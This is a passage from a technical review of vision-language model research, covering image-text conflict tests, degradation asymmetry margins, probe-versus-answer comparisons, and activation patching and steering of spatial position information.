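| Image head × 10 | 96.3 | 47.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Caption head × 10 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 96.3 | 95.6 |

The heads had similar effects on datasets not used to choose them, except for the router head on bird colours. None of them fixes the problem, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 images stays below 50% even after a tenfold boost. Pan and colleagues compared a related method with a random control. Shifting the attention of 30 selected heads in Qwen3-VL towards the image raised the share of answers that followed the image from 47.3% to 79.5%, while shifting 30 random heads left it at 47.5%.

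### Making one source harder to read

A single conflict test shows whether a model prefers the image or the text, but not how strongly. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, therefore degraded one source step by step while keeping the other clean.

Their first items come from GSM8K and SVAMP, two collections of arithmetic word problems. They turned one problem into a picture of black text on white and paired it with the next problem in the collection as ordinary text. In one example, the answer is 18 for the picture and 3 for the text. The prompt calls the two "Source A" and "Source B", and the picture is A in every other item.

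| Level | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Light | Blur of radius 1 | 8% of characters corrupted |
| Moderate | Blur of radius 2, some pixel noise | 18% corrupted |
| Heavy | Blur of radius 3, more noise, lower contrast | 35% corrupted |

Each corrupted character is either deleted or replaced by a random letter or digit, and the spaces stay in place.

Generated answers are a coarse measure, because a model that already follows the text on every item cannot follow it any more often. Ghosh and colleagues therefore used the probabilities that the model gives to the two candidate answers. If a_T is the text's answer, a_I the image's answer, and |a| the number of tokens in an answer, the margin is

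m = log p(a_T) / |a_T| − log p(a_I) / |a_I|

A positive margin favours the text. Two differences between the clean and heavy levels then show how far the model moves towards the source that stays clean:

R_I = m(image heavily degraded) − m(clean)

R_T = m(clean) − m(text heavily degraded)

The asymmetry A = R_T − R_I is positive if the model moves further when the text is the degraded source.

Here is an invented case for the answers 3 (one token) and 18 (two tokens, "1" and "8").

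| Condition | p("3") | p("1"), then p("8") | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 0.40 | 0.50, 0.80 | −0.92 + 0.46 = −0.46 |
| Image heavily degraded | 0.50 | 0.20, 0.80 | −0.69 + 0.92 = 0.22 |
| Text heavily degraded | 0.10 | 0.80, 0.90 | −2.30 + 0.16 = −2.14 |

So R_I is 0.22 + 0.46 = 0.68, R_T is −0.46 + 2.14 = 1.68, and A is 1.00. (The margins use unrounded logarithms.) In the first row, the margin favours the image even though both answers have a total probability of 0.40, because averaging over tokens raises the score of the longer answer. Ghosh and colleagues repeated the analysis with no length correction and with a partial one, which changed the size of A but never its sign.

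### From arithmetic to charts

For the second set, Ghosh and colleagues took questions about charts from an existing benchmark and, for each one, wrote a short report that supports a different answer. In one item, California's poverty rate in 2019 is 11.8 in the chart and 14.8 in the report. After two of the authors checked every item, 229 remained. The table gives the median asymmetry for the six open models, which have 2 to 8 billion parameters.

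| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | Chart against report | Table image against report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1.11 | 1.39 | −1.22 | −0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.06 | −0.73 | −1.36 | −1.70 |
| Idefics3-8B | 3.88 | 6.00 | −2.18 | −2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.95 | 3.52 | −1.16 | −0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.62 | 1.23 | −0.28 | −0.39 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.31 | 3.55 | −0.96 | −0.70 |

On arithmetic, five of the six models moved away from degraded text more than from degraded images. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose asymmetry was close to zero on GSM8K and negative on SVAMP. On the charts, all six models instead moved away from the degraded chart more than from the degraded report.

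Heavy blur may destroy more of a chart than heavy corruption destroys of a report. To check this, Ghosh and colleagues gave each model only the degraded source and measured what proportion of its accuracy it lost. They then fitted a line through the levels to estimate the shift in the margin per unit of this loss. For Qwen2-VL-2B on charts, the slope was 2.90 for the chart and 1.74 for the report. The corrected difference was negative for all six models on charts and positive for the same five on arithmetic. The correction is rough because each line rests on only three degraded levels.

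In a second check, on format, Ghosh and colleagues replaced each chart with an image of a plain table of the same numbers. The asymmetry stayed negative for every model (last column of the results table), so the reversal does not require bars and axes. The arithmetic and chart items still differ in several other ways. The arithmetic items pair two unrelated problems, while the chart items pair two answers to one question, and the report states its answer outright. Ghosh and colleagues accept that they cannot say which difference matters.

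Ghosh and colleagues also tested two commercial models, using generated answers because the services do not give the probabilities needed to compute the margin. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash both moved away from degraded charts more than from degraded reports. GPT-5.6-Luna also matched the arithmetic result, moving further from degraded text (A = 0.29, computed from shares of answers). They did not run Gemini on arithmetic. InternVL2-8B, an open model that they could test only through its answers, moved away from degraded reports more than from degraded charts.

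The commercial models' answers suggest that the reversal may largely reflect a different starting preference, since a model can only abandon a source that it was following. With a lightly blurred chart, GPT-5.6-Luna still followed the chart in 96.5% of the answers that matched a source, so degrading the report could hardly push it further toward the chart. On arithmetic, it started out following the text in 60–66% of cases. This explanation applies less to the margins, which can keep moving after the answers have stopped changing.

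### "Blind faith in text"

The best-known claim from conflict tests is that VLMs trust text too much. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions about images and added to each question a correct description, a wrong description (both written by GPT-4o) or an unrelated Wikipedia passage. On VQA questions with a wrong description, LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave the text's answer in 85.5% of the cases where it followed either the image or the text, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 28.7%. They called this "blind faith in text". But the share varied a great deal. It was 27.1% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for Claude Sonnet, and below 1% for both on a task of identifying a website's brand.

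Later results make a general preference for text unlikely. Two of the four models that Hua and colleagues tested favoured the image. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (*Mixed Signals*, 2025) found that models favour text on simple questions and shift towards images as questions get more complex. A single model's preference can also change between benchmarks. In Pan and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the answer that matched the image 6.9% of the time on one benchmark and 51.2% on another.

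Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation for much of this variation. They measured the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer with the question alone (π₀), with each source added separately, and with both. They then fitted

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

where s is the log-odds with both sources, e_T and e_V are the changes that the text and the image each produce alone, and the two β are weights fitted for each model and dataset. For four open models, the formula explained 69–86% of the variation in s on new items with combinations of blur and corrupted text that they had not used for fitting.

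With clean inputs, the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image, as expected when the text states the answer and the model has to work it out from the image. Two of the three datasets reused Deng and colleagues' own passages. On RealworldQA, a set of everyday photographs, Qwen3.5-4B gave the text 0.675 times the weight of the image. But the text was 2.88 times as strong, so it contributed 0.675 × 2.88 = 1.94 times as much as the image, and the model followed the text. Only Qwen2.5-VL-3B clearly weighted text more than images on some datasets, and Gemma3-4B was close to neutral.

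A source can lose much of its strength while the model still answers correctly from it. In Pan and colleagues' test, a moderate blur lowered accuracy on the image alone from 85.4% to 77.4%, but cut image-following from 47.3% to 14.1%. Ghosh and colleagues' correction for lost accuracy may therefore leave some of the difference between charts and reports in place. The change in log-odds that each source produces alone would be a better measure.

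Unequal difficulty can also reverse a comparison between models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, measured a model's uncertainty about each source as the entropy H of its answer when it had only that source. They defined relative uncertainty as

ΔH = 2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

All six models followed the text steadily less often as ΔH rose. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but mainly because more of the images were easy for it. Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger underlying preference for images, since it kept following the image even when the text was considerably easier.

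### Wording and order

The result of a test can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues first presented the text as the problem and the image as an attachment, and later used neutral labels. The change cut the asymmetry of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on GSM8K from 0.81 to 0.06 but increased it for two other models.

The order of the image and text has a larger effect. *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) swapped only the image and the conflicting description, keeping the instructions first and the question last. With the image second, three vision models followed it 12 to 28 points more often on two datasets. With an unrelated description, the swap made little difference.

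Deng and colleagues had reported the opposite, that text has more influence when it comes first. Li and colleagues traced the disagreement to the instructions, which moved together with the text in Deng and colleagues' study. They reran the test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 807 questions that the model could answer from either the image or the text alone. Moving the image last lowered the rate at which the model followed the image by 28.6 points with the original layout, but raised it by 9.5 points when the instructions stayed in place.

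Order also affects larger commercial models. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting passages, one as text and one as a picture of text. On one dataset, eight of the models, including GPT-4o, changed their preferred format when the order was swapped. GPT-5.4 preferred the picture in both orders, slightly when it came first (1.8 on a scale from −100 to 100) and strongly when it came second (63.4). Experimenters should therefore run both orders and report the average and the difference.

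### Answers that match neither source

The share of text-following leaves out every answer that matches neither source, and there can be many. In Pan and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL, almost every answer on one benchmark matched the image or the text, but 29% of answers on another matched neither. Deng and colleagues found that such answers are common when a model is unsure about both sources. In their VQA test, Qwen2-VL-7B followed the wrong text in only 29.2% of the cases included in the share, but its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 50.8%, so many of its answers probably matched neither source.

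Degradation makes this worse, because the items that still get a usable answer at the heaviest level may not be typical of the rest. On the chart conflicts, Phi-3.5-Vision gave usable answers at every required level for only nine of the 229 items, so Ghosh and colleagues did not analyse its generated answers there. The probability margin covers every item because it scores both candidates each time, but it forces a choice between two answers when the model might have given a third. On the arithmetic items where a generated answer matched one source, the margin favoured the same source 75.4% of the time. An experimenter who reports the margin should therefore also report how often the model's generated answers agree with it and how many match neither source.

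## Comparing what a probe finds with what the model answers

The conflict tests by Hua and colleagues suggested that a model can encode a fact about a picture and still answer wrongly. Other studies look for such cases more systematically, by comparing probes with the model's answers to the same questions:

1. The experimenter asks the model a set of questions with known answers, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat, and scores its written answers.
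2. She trains a probe on the vision encoder's output for other pictures, with the same answer options, and scores it on the test pictures.
3. She repeats this at the projection, which converts the encoder's vectors to the language model's format, and at the language model's last layer.

If the probe scores 90% at the encoder and the model's written answers score 30%, the information was probably in the encoder's output but did not reach the answer. The stage at which the probe's accuracy falls suggests where the information was lost.

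### Accuracy at each stage

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on four generative VLMs and three contrastive ones. The tasks were recognising common objects, telling apart breeds of dog and species of bird, counting one to four objects, and saying whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. The counting and position questions used computer-generated scenes from the PaintSkills dataset. For each probe, they trained a linear classifier on the average of an image's vectors. At the language model's output, they averaged the hidden states of the tokens in its answer instead.

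| LLaVA-1.5-7B, per cent correct | Probe on encoder | Probe on projection | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

The projection preserves nearly all the information that probes can extract from the encoder. The loss occurs later, in the language model, and is by far the largest for breeds and species. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA are about dog breeds. A larger language model helps somewhat. The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT named 49.4% of dog breeds correctly, compared with 31.0% for the 7-billion version, but a probe on its encoder reached 91.0%.

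In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps on tasks such as estimating depth and matching points between images. The VLMs performed near chance, although their encoders did much better. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), the gap is much larger when a model has to match shapes or regions that have no common name.

InstructBLIP shows a different kind of gap. On photographs of common objects from Pascal VOC, a probe on its language model's output scored 95.0%, while its written answers scored 70.0%. The information reached the output, but the model failed to state it in the expected form.

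As a control, Chandhok and colleagues retrained the LLaVA-NeXT probes on shuffled labels. Accuracy fell to 5–6% on breeds and 23–25% on positions, about chance level, so luck cannot explain the original probes' scores.

### Spatial questions reverse the pattern

On the position questions, some models' written answers are better than the probes on their encoders. Guessing gets 25%.

| Position of two objects, per cent correct | Probe on encoder | Probe on projection | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
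|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 27.7 | 25.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 50.4 | 57.0 | 27.7 | 26.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.5 | 49.0 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 |

LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74.0% of these questions correctly, while a text-only version of LLaVA's language model got 25.6%. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder and the projection, so the encoder's output must contain spatial information that the probe failed to extract. Chandhok and colleagues conclude instead that the encoder loses spatial information and that the language model makes up for some of the loss, because about 35% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples concern spatial arrangement. But fine-tuning can't restore facts about a particular picture that the encoder has dropped.

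Averaging is the likely reason. If the dog patches and the cat patches each record an object and its place, the average over all patches is nearly the same when the two animals swap sides. A probe on this average might still detect whether the animals are side by side or one above the other, but then have to guess which animal is in which position. That would give 50%, almost exactly what every encoder probe in the table scored. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the study of coloured blocks, had the same problem with averaged features.

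Studies that keep the objects separate, as SpatialProbe did, find much more. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera, using scenes where an object's size or height in the picture points to the wrong answer. The models' answers shifted towards the misleading cue, but probes could read the correct order from the two objects' image vectors even when the model had answered wrongly. In *CueClash*, a linear probe on the image vectors entering the language model accounted for 86% of the variation in depth, much of which was missing from the maps the model drew.

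Response Wide Shut is good evidence that models lose information about breeds and counts before they answer. It is poor evidence about spatial relations in the encoder, because the models' answers there are more accurate than the probe, which suggests that the probe is too weak.

### Blurring the part of the picture that matters

A model may also give the same answer whatever the relevant part of the picture shows. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measures this by blurring the region that a question asks about. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", a program extracts the word "spoon", a detector draws a box around the most likely spoon, and a third program outlines it. If the detector finds nothing, the whole image gets the blur. The Visual Sensitivity Index is

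VSI = KL(p(· | image, question) ‖ p(· | blurred image, question))

where p is the model's distribution over the next token. Zhang counts a model as insensitive on a question if the index is below 0.05. This allows a noticeable change. If the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80% and "no" takes up the rest, the index is only 0.037.

Across six open models and three benchmarks, 40–97% of the questions fell below the threshold. The models do respond to the picture as a whole, since blurring all of it left only 6% of a sample of Qwen3-VL-8B's questions below 0.05, compared with 41.5% for the local blur. Different models tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40.

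To test whether the encoders had encoded the blur, Zhang took 83 images on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to the blur and trained a linear probe on each model's encoder to distinguish the blurred version from the original. Zhang kept both versions of each image on the same side of the train-test split. The probes were right 72–79% of the time, while the models' most likely answer token changed on only 2–11% of the images. On images where Qwen3-VL-8B was sensitive to the blur, the probes were right 86–91% of the time.

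Zhang subtracts the percentage of answers that change under blur from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 66–71 points for every model. This overstates the disconnect, because a probe that guessed would score 50%, while a model that ignored the blur would change 0% of its answers. Even a probe that guessed would therefore produce a gap of about 40 points or more.

The probe and the model also do different tasks. The probe detects blur, while the model has to say whether there is a spoon. If a blurred spoon is still recognisable, or if there was no spoon, the answer should stay the same. Most of the insensitive answers were right. Among the fifth of questions with the lowest index, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5% on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, and 15.0% on MMVP, which tests basic visual features. The fifth with the highest index had an error rate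 of 0% on POPE but 25.0% on MMVP, so low sensitivity doesn't reliably indicate a mistake.

Qwen3-VL responded to 28% of the POPE questions with meaningless repetition. Zhang excluded these responses from the accuracy figures but not from the sensitivity analysis. This is another problem, because a model stuck in repetition may be unaffected by a blur for reasons unrelated to vision. The study shows that an encoder can register a change that has almost no effect on the output, but not that the model needed that change to answer correctly.

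### How many errors come from unused evidence?

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, avoid this mismatch by probing for the correct answer itself. They look only at questions the model got wrong and ask whether its image tokens contained evidence for the right answer. The questions concern the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph. Suppose a traffic light is red and the model says "green". Their probe, VELens, works as follows:

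1. It takes the hidden states of the image tokens inside the traffic light's box at every layer of the language model.
2. It passes each hidden state through the model's own output layer, which normally chooses the next word. This gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary.
3. It scores each token by the share of competing colour words that rank below "red". If "red" ranks above six of seven other colours, the score is 0.86.
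4. It combines the tokens' scores into one number per layer, and a small classifier decides from these numbers whether "red" is present. The classifier's training labels come from human annotations of the photographs.

A second classifier tests whether the model has located the object by comparing tokens inside the box with tokens outside it. Veikherman and colleagues attribute an error to unused evidence if both classifiers give a positive result. The best combination of probes had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For locating the object, a probe on attention weights did better than VELens.

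By this measure, unused evidence accounts for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derive a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with unused evidence and p the share in which the probe detects evidence. They then add noise to the object and let q be the share of errors in which the probe no longer detects any. They assume that the probe would correctly report missing evidence at least this often when evidence really is missing. The errors without evidence make up 1 − μ of the total, so

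(1 − μ) q ≤ 1 − p, and therefore μ ≥ 1 − (1 − p)/q

For LLaVA, the published bound of 77.5% implies that q is about 0.69. For Qwen the bound is 61.0%.

The bound depends on how much noise they add. It would be zero with no noise and would approach 84.4% as the noise increased. They chose 30% noise, which they judged to weaken the evidence without changing the right answer. The assumption about q could also fail. Suppose an annotator labelled a chair brown, the model encoded its colour wrongly, and the box also contains some brown floor. The probe might find evidence for "brown" in the floor. Noise over the whole region would hide the floor too, so q would overstate how reliably the probe detects missing evidence.

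VELens also has an easier task than the model, because it is given the object's location and only has to check the correct answer. The model must find the object and choose among all possible answers. The classifier might accept both "red" and "green" for the same traffic light. Running it on the model's wrong answers would show how often this happens.

Two other results help in judging the estimate. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object's true location, they corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12% of the others. The errors the probe picks out are therefore easier to fix, although about three quarters of them remained. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied pictures that contradict a familiar count, as a dog with five legs would. When Qwen answered with the familiar number, a probe on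 at least one middle layer gave the true number a probability above one half in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Later layers increasingly favoured the familiar number. These shares are lower than VELens's, and counting a success at any one of many layers probably raises them.

A probe may also find the parts of an answer without showing whether the model will answer correctly. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), probes on the last input token identified which items belonged to the correct solution with an AUC of 0.685–0.729, but predicted whether the model would answer correctly with an AUC of only 0.521–0.611. An object and its colour are two such parts, and a question about a relation between objects requires more.

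### Is the comparison fair?

In all these comparisons, some of the gap between probe and model may come from the probe's training rather than from the model failing to use its information. The probe trains on many labelled examples of the exact task it is tested on, and it chooses from a fixed list of answers. The model usually gets one question, with no examples, and has to answer in words.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, reply by giving the probe no more capacity than the model's own output layer. Both are linear and read the same final hidden state, which the output layer turns into the first token of the answer. They asked models that process video to count how often an action repeats in a clip, from one to 20 times. In the synthetic clips, which each last four seconds, a single feature such as an object's size changes periodically. The table gives the average error in repetitions.

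| Average error in repetitions | Model's answer, real videos | Probe, real videos | Model's answer, synthetic clips | Probe, synthetic clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 3.91 | 2.49 | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.88 | 3.05 | 7.77 | 0.59 |

Even at equal capacity, the comparison favors the probe, because the output layer is used for every word and every task, while the experimenters fitted the probe to this task on 1,000 clips. The probe learned that all counts lie between one and 20. A program that always answered "10" would be off by 5.0 on average, which is a smaller error than Qwen3-VL's on both sets. Knowing the range therefore explains part of the gap, but it can't explain an error as low as 0.6 on the synthetic clips, where neither the length of the clip nor any single frame reveals the count. The final hidden state contains the count, but in a form that the model's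 output layer does not convert into the right number.

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the true number of objects in a picture and one to predict the model's answer. Both probes received the same kind of training, so training alone cannot explain a difference between them. The probe for the true count reached its best accuracy in earlier layers than the probe for the model's answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues also report that the two probes use nearly unrelated directions in the hidden states. This is weaker evidence, because flexible probes can reach the same accuracy with very different weights. Training two probes for the true count from different random starts would show how much similarity to expect.

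The most direct way to meet the objection is to train the model too. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) showed models surfaces covered in dots and asked for the angle of the slant, which could be judged only from the distortion of the dots. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was off by 48.3° on average and mostly gave one of the same few angles. Four labelled examples in the prompt did not help. A linear probe on the image vectors entering the language model, trained on 2,000 labelled images, was off by 14.5°. Fine-tuning the model on labelled images reduced its error to 18.9° after three passes through the data and to 4.7° after 100. By then it was more accurate than the probe, although its answers still clustered around certain values.

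This result partly supports the objection. Much of the original gap arose because the model had never learned the task, not because it was permanently unable to use the information. Fu and colleagues' project page for *Hidden in plain sight* reports that, in a related experiment, adding up to ten learned vectors to the prompt helped only a little, and fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projection. Fine-tuning the language model does not change the image vectors, so the gain must come from information that the original model was not using. However, the language model also has far more parameters to adjust, which makes the size of its advantage harder to interpret.

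The drop in score between two probes with the same training is the finding least affected by the objection that training gives a probe an advantage over the model. On breeds and species, Chandhok and colleagues' probe for LLaVA-1.5 scored 88.0% at the projection and 30.0% at the language model's output, with the same labels and the same kind of classifier. The second probe may only recover the answer the model has chosen, since it reads the hidden states of the answer's tokens. Even so, information about the breed was easy to read before the language model and mostly unreadable after it. The objection weakens figures that compare a trained probe with a model that had no such training more, including the share of errors that VELens attributes to unused evidence.

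A high probe score at the encoder also doesn't reliably predict how well the whole model will work. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compared VLMs with different encoders and found that the base-size version of one encoder did better than the small version under a linear probe but gave a worse VLM. To test whether a model could use what a probe finds, an experimenter should freeze the encoder, fine-tune the language model on the probe's training examples, and report the model's accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

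## Changing a model's activations to see what it uses

A probe is separate from the model, so its success doesn't show that any later layer uses the information it detects. A researcher can test whether a later layer does with a four-step intervention.

1. She uses a probe, or the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of inputs, to find a direction u (a vector of length one) that seems to carry the property. She can also pick a set of tokens or attention heads.
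2. During a run she replaces the hidden state h with the one from another input, removes the direction by computing h − (h · u) u, or adds to it by computing h + αu, where α sets the strength.
3. She makes a change of the same size somewhere else, such as along a random direction or at randomly chosen tokens.
4. She compares how much each change alters the answer.

Replacing a hidden state with one from a run on another input, often called activation patching, is most informative when the two inputs differ in only one respect. For example, one photograph might show a man wearing a hat and an edited copy might show him holding it. If copying one hidden state from the edited photograph's run into the original's changes the answer from "wearing" to "holding", that state carries information that the model uses. Keeping the inputs otherwise the same matters because almost any large change to a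 hidden state will alter some answers.

### Indices for places in the picture

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, used this method to study how Qwen2-VL-7B tracks which colour belongs to which shape. They gave the model pictures of coloured shapes with an unfinished caption, such as "This is an image with a red square and a", to complete with the remaining object. At the last token, hidden states in layers 19–20 grouped by that object's position, and those in layers 23–27 grouped by its colour and shape. This suggests that the model first identifies the position of the object to describe and then retrieves its colour and shape.

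To test this, they ran the model on a picture of two objects, A and B, where the caption already named A. They then copied the output of one attention head at the last token from a second run, in which A and B had traded places. B's place in the second picture is A's place in the first. A head that carries a place should therefore make the model name A's colour, while a head that carries a colour should change nothing. In a second test, B kept its place but became a different object, C, so only heads that carry colour should have an effect. They scored each head by

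s = [z′(expected) − z′(original)] − [z(expected) − z(original)]

where z is the model's score for an answer token in the normal run and z′ its score after the change. Heads that carry a place were mostly in layers 18–21, and heads that carry a colour in layers 21–27.

Assouel and colleagues also altered the keys of the image patches, the vectors that determine how much attention each patch receives. They averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many pictures, then added this average to the keys of one object's patches and subtracted it from those of the other. If the model finds objects by position, it should then report the wrong object's colour. It did so with 93–99% effectiveness when they changed layers 21–28. The effect was much weaker when they changed the earlier layers or all layers at once.

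Weak location information may also explain some of the model's errors. In a three-by-three grid, the model named the missing object correctly 99% of the time when the objects were distinct, but 89% of the time when they shared colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues raised the lower figure to 94% by replacing the last token's hidden state at layer 18 with an average from the pictures with distinct objects. In a four-by-four grid, the corresponding figures were 79%, 59% and 70%. However, they chose the average that matched the correct location, so the replacement in effect gave the model that location. The gain shows that later layers can use clear location information, and the remaining gap suggests that location is not the only problem.

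In a follow-up, *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied Molmo-7B, a model trained to write down the coordinates of each object as it counts. Replacing the attention map for one object with the map for another made the model more likely to write the other object's coordinates. The effect peaked sharply in layer 19. When they inserted the map of a later object, the model skipped the objects in between and continued from there. So in this case the attention map influences the output, which a high attention weight alone cannot show.

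### Adding "left" or "right" to a word

The place indices in Qwen2-VL were in the attention from the last token to the image. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked at the words that name the objects. (This is Raphi Kang, not the Kang of the three-head study.) They first ran models on a photograph and its mirror image with the same question, such as whether the dog is to the left or right of the cat. At one layer, they replaced some of the hidden states from the first run with those from the second and computed

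shift = (P_original − P_changed) / (P_original − P_mirror)

where P is the probability of the answer that was right for the original photograph. A shift of 0 means that the replacement had no effect, and 1 means that the model answered as if it had received the mirror image. Replacing the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers and little in later ones, while replacing the text tokens did the reverse. Replacing only the object names had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers, which suggests that information about position passes through those words on its way to the answer.

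The control changed the photograph's colours instead of mirroring it, which produced erratic shifts of up to 20 times the original difference. This control is weak because new colours hardly change the answer to a left-right question. The formula then divides by a number close to zero, so the result would be erratic whatever the hidden states contain.

Next, they extracted a vector for each place. They pasted each object into every cell of a four-by-four grid on random backgrounds, asked whether the object was there, and recorded the hidden state φ of the object's name. For N objects, the vector for cell (i, j) is

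Δ(i, j) = (1/N) Σₒ [φ(o, i, j) − φ̄(o)]

where φ̄(o) is the average for object o over all 16 cells. Subtracting it removes what the word itself contributes and leaves what the place contributes. In two-dimensional plots, the 16 vectors formed an approximate grid.

To test whether models use these vectors, Kang and colleagues took the hidden state at the object's name, added the vector for one side of the picture and subtracted the vector for the opposite side. In 11 models, on photographs from COCO, this reversed which answer was more likely in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The gap is large enough to conclude that the vectors influence the answer. The rate for random vectors is high, perhaps because the changes were very large. By the published formula, each added vector is five times as long as the hidden state it changes, although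 Kang and colleagues also write that the hidden state keeps roughly its original length.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, vectors that changed an object's height also changed the model's answers about whether it was in front of or behind another object, so the model doesn't keep height and depth separate. Kang and colleagues could also predict most of the variation in the vectors from the codes that mark each patch's position (R² of at least 0.85). Left and right may have been easy to read in earlier probes simply because the model receives each patch's position. The vectors probably come largely from that input, but the steering test shows that the models use the vectors.

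### Where the position information comes from

Neither study settled whether the vision encoder or the language model creates this information. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pictures of three items in a row or column, with prompts such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". It used only questions that the model answered correctly.

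Cui and colleagues trained probes on the image vectors entering the language model to predict whether an object came first, second or third. The probes were nearly perfect on new pictures. When applied to the background, they made the same prediction for patches above and below an object as for the object itself, forming a strip across the picture.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, they then exchanged the vectors of the left and right squares, using a second picture chosen so that each square kept its colour and only its position information changed. Exchanging only the squares' own patches did not reliably change the answer. Exchanging the squares together with their strips, at the input or at any layer up to 24, switched the answer to the square on the other side. Intervening only on the object's patches would have wrongly suggested that the model does not use position information in its image tokens.

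One experiment tested what the language model can do on its own by removing the layout from the image vectors. It replaced each item's vectors with those of the same item shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's vectors with those of an empty picture. Chance accuracy is 33%.

| Per cent correct | Squares, normal | Squares, layout removed | Objects, normal | Objects, layout removed |
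|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100 | 60 | 100 | 43 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100 | 62 | 96 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 | 57 | 99 | 54 |
| Pixtral-12B | 55 | 41 | 63 | 42 |

Accuracy mostly stayed above chance. With the layout removed, swapping only the squares' patches now switched the answer in Qwen2-VL-7B, but only in layers 11–20. Cui and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is the main source of position information and that the language model can rebuild some of it as a backup, presumably because it still receives the image tokens in grid order.

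The drop in accuracy may exaggerate the encoder's share, because the replacement vectors indicate that all three items are in the middle, which contradicts the order of the tokens. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 19%, well below chance, which suggests that the contradiction led it to wrong answers.

Pixtral is an exception. Exchanging strips changed its answers only in layers 8–17 of the language model, and removing the layout raised its accuracy on a third set of pictures from 55% to 78%. It seems to build its position information in the language model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, exchanging strips in the input vectors alone had no effect, but exchanging them from the language model's first layer onward changed the answers. The model adds image features at several layers, so the later additions can restore the layout. For colour, however, Du and colleagues had found that only the first of these entry points mattered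 in the same model.

Cui and colleagues also tried to correct errors on COCO photographs by adding the probes' directions to every image token. This corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's failures and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. But they used the right answer to each question to choose the best strength for it. In a fairer test, they chose one strength using some of the failures and applied it to the others. The COCO rows combine their results for horizontal and vertical questions.

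| Remaining failures corrected | Position directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, Qwen2-VL-2B | 18 of 52 (35%) | 9 of 52 (17%) |
| COCO, Gemma-3-4B | 15 of 62 (24%) | 7 of 62 (11%) |
| What'sUp, Qwen2-VL-2B | 15 of 33 (45%) | 0 of 33 |
| What'sUp, Gemma-3-4B | 78 of 134 (58%) | 17 of 134 (13%) |

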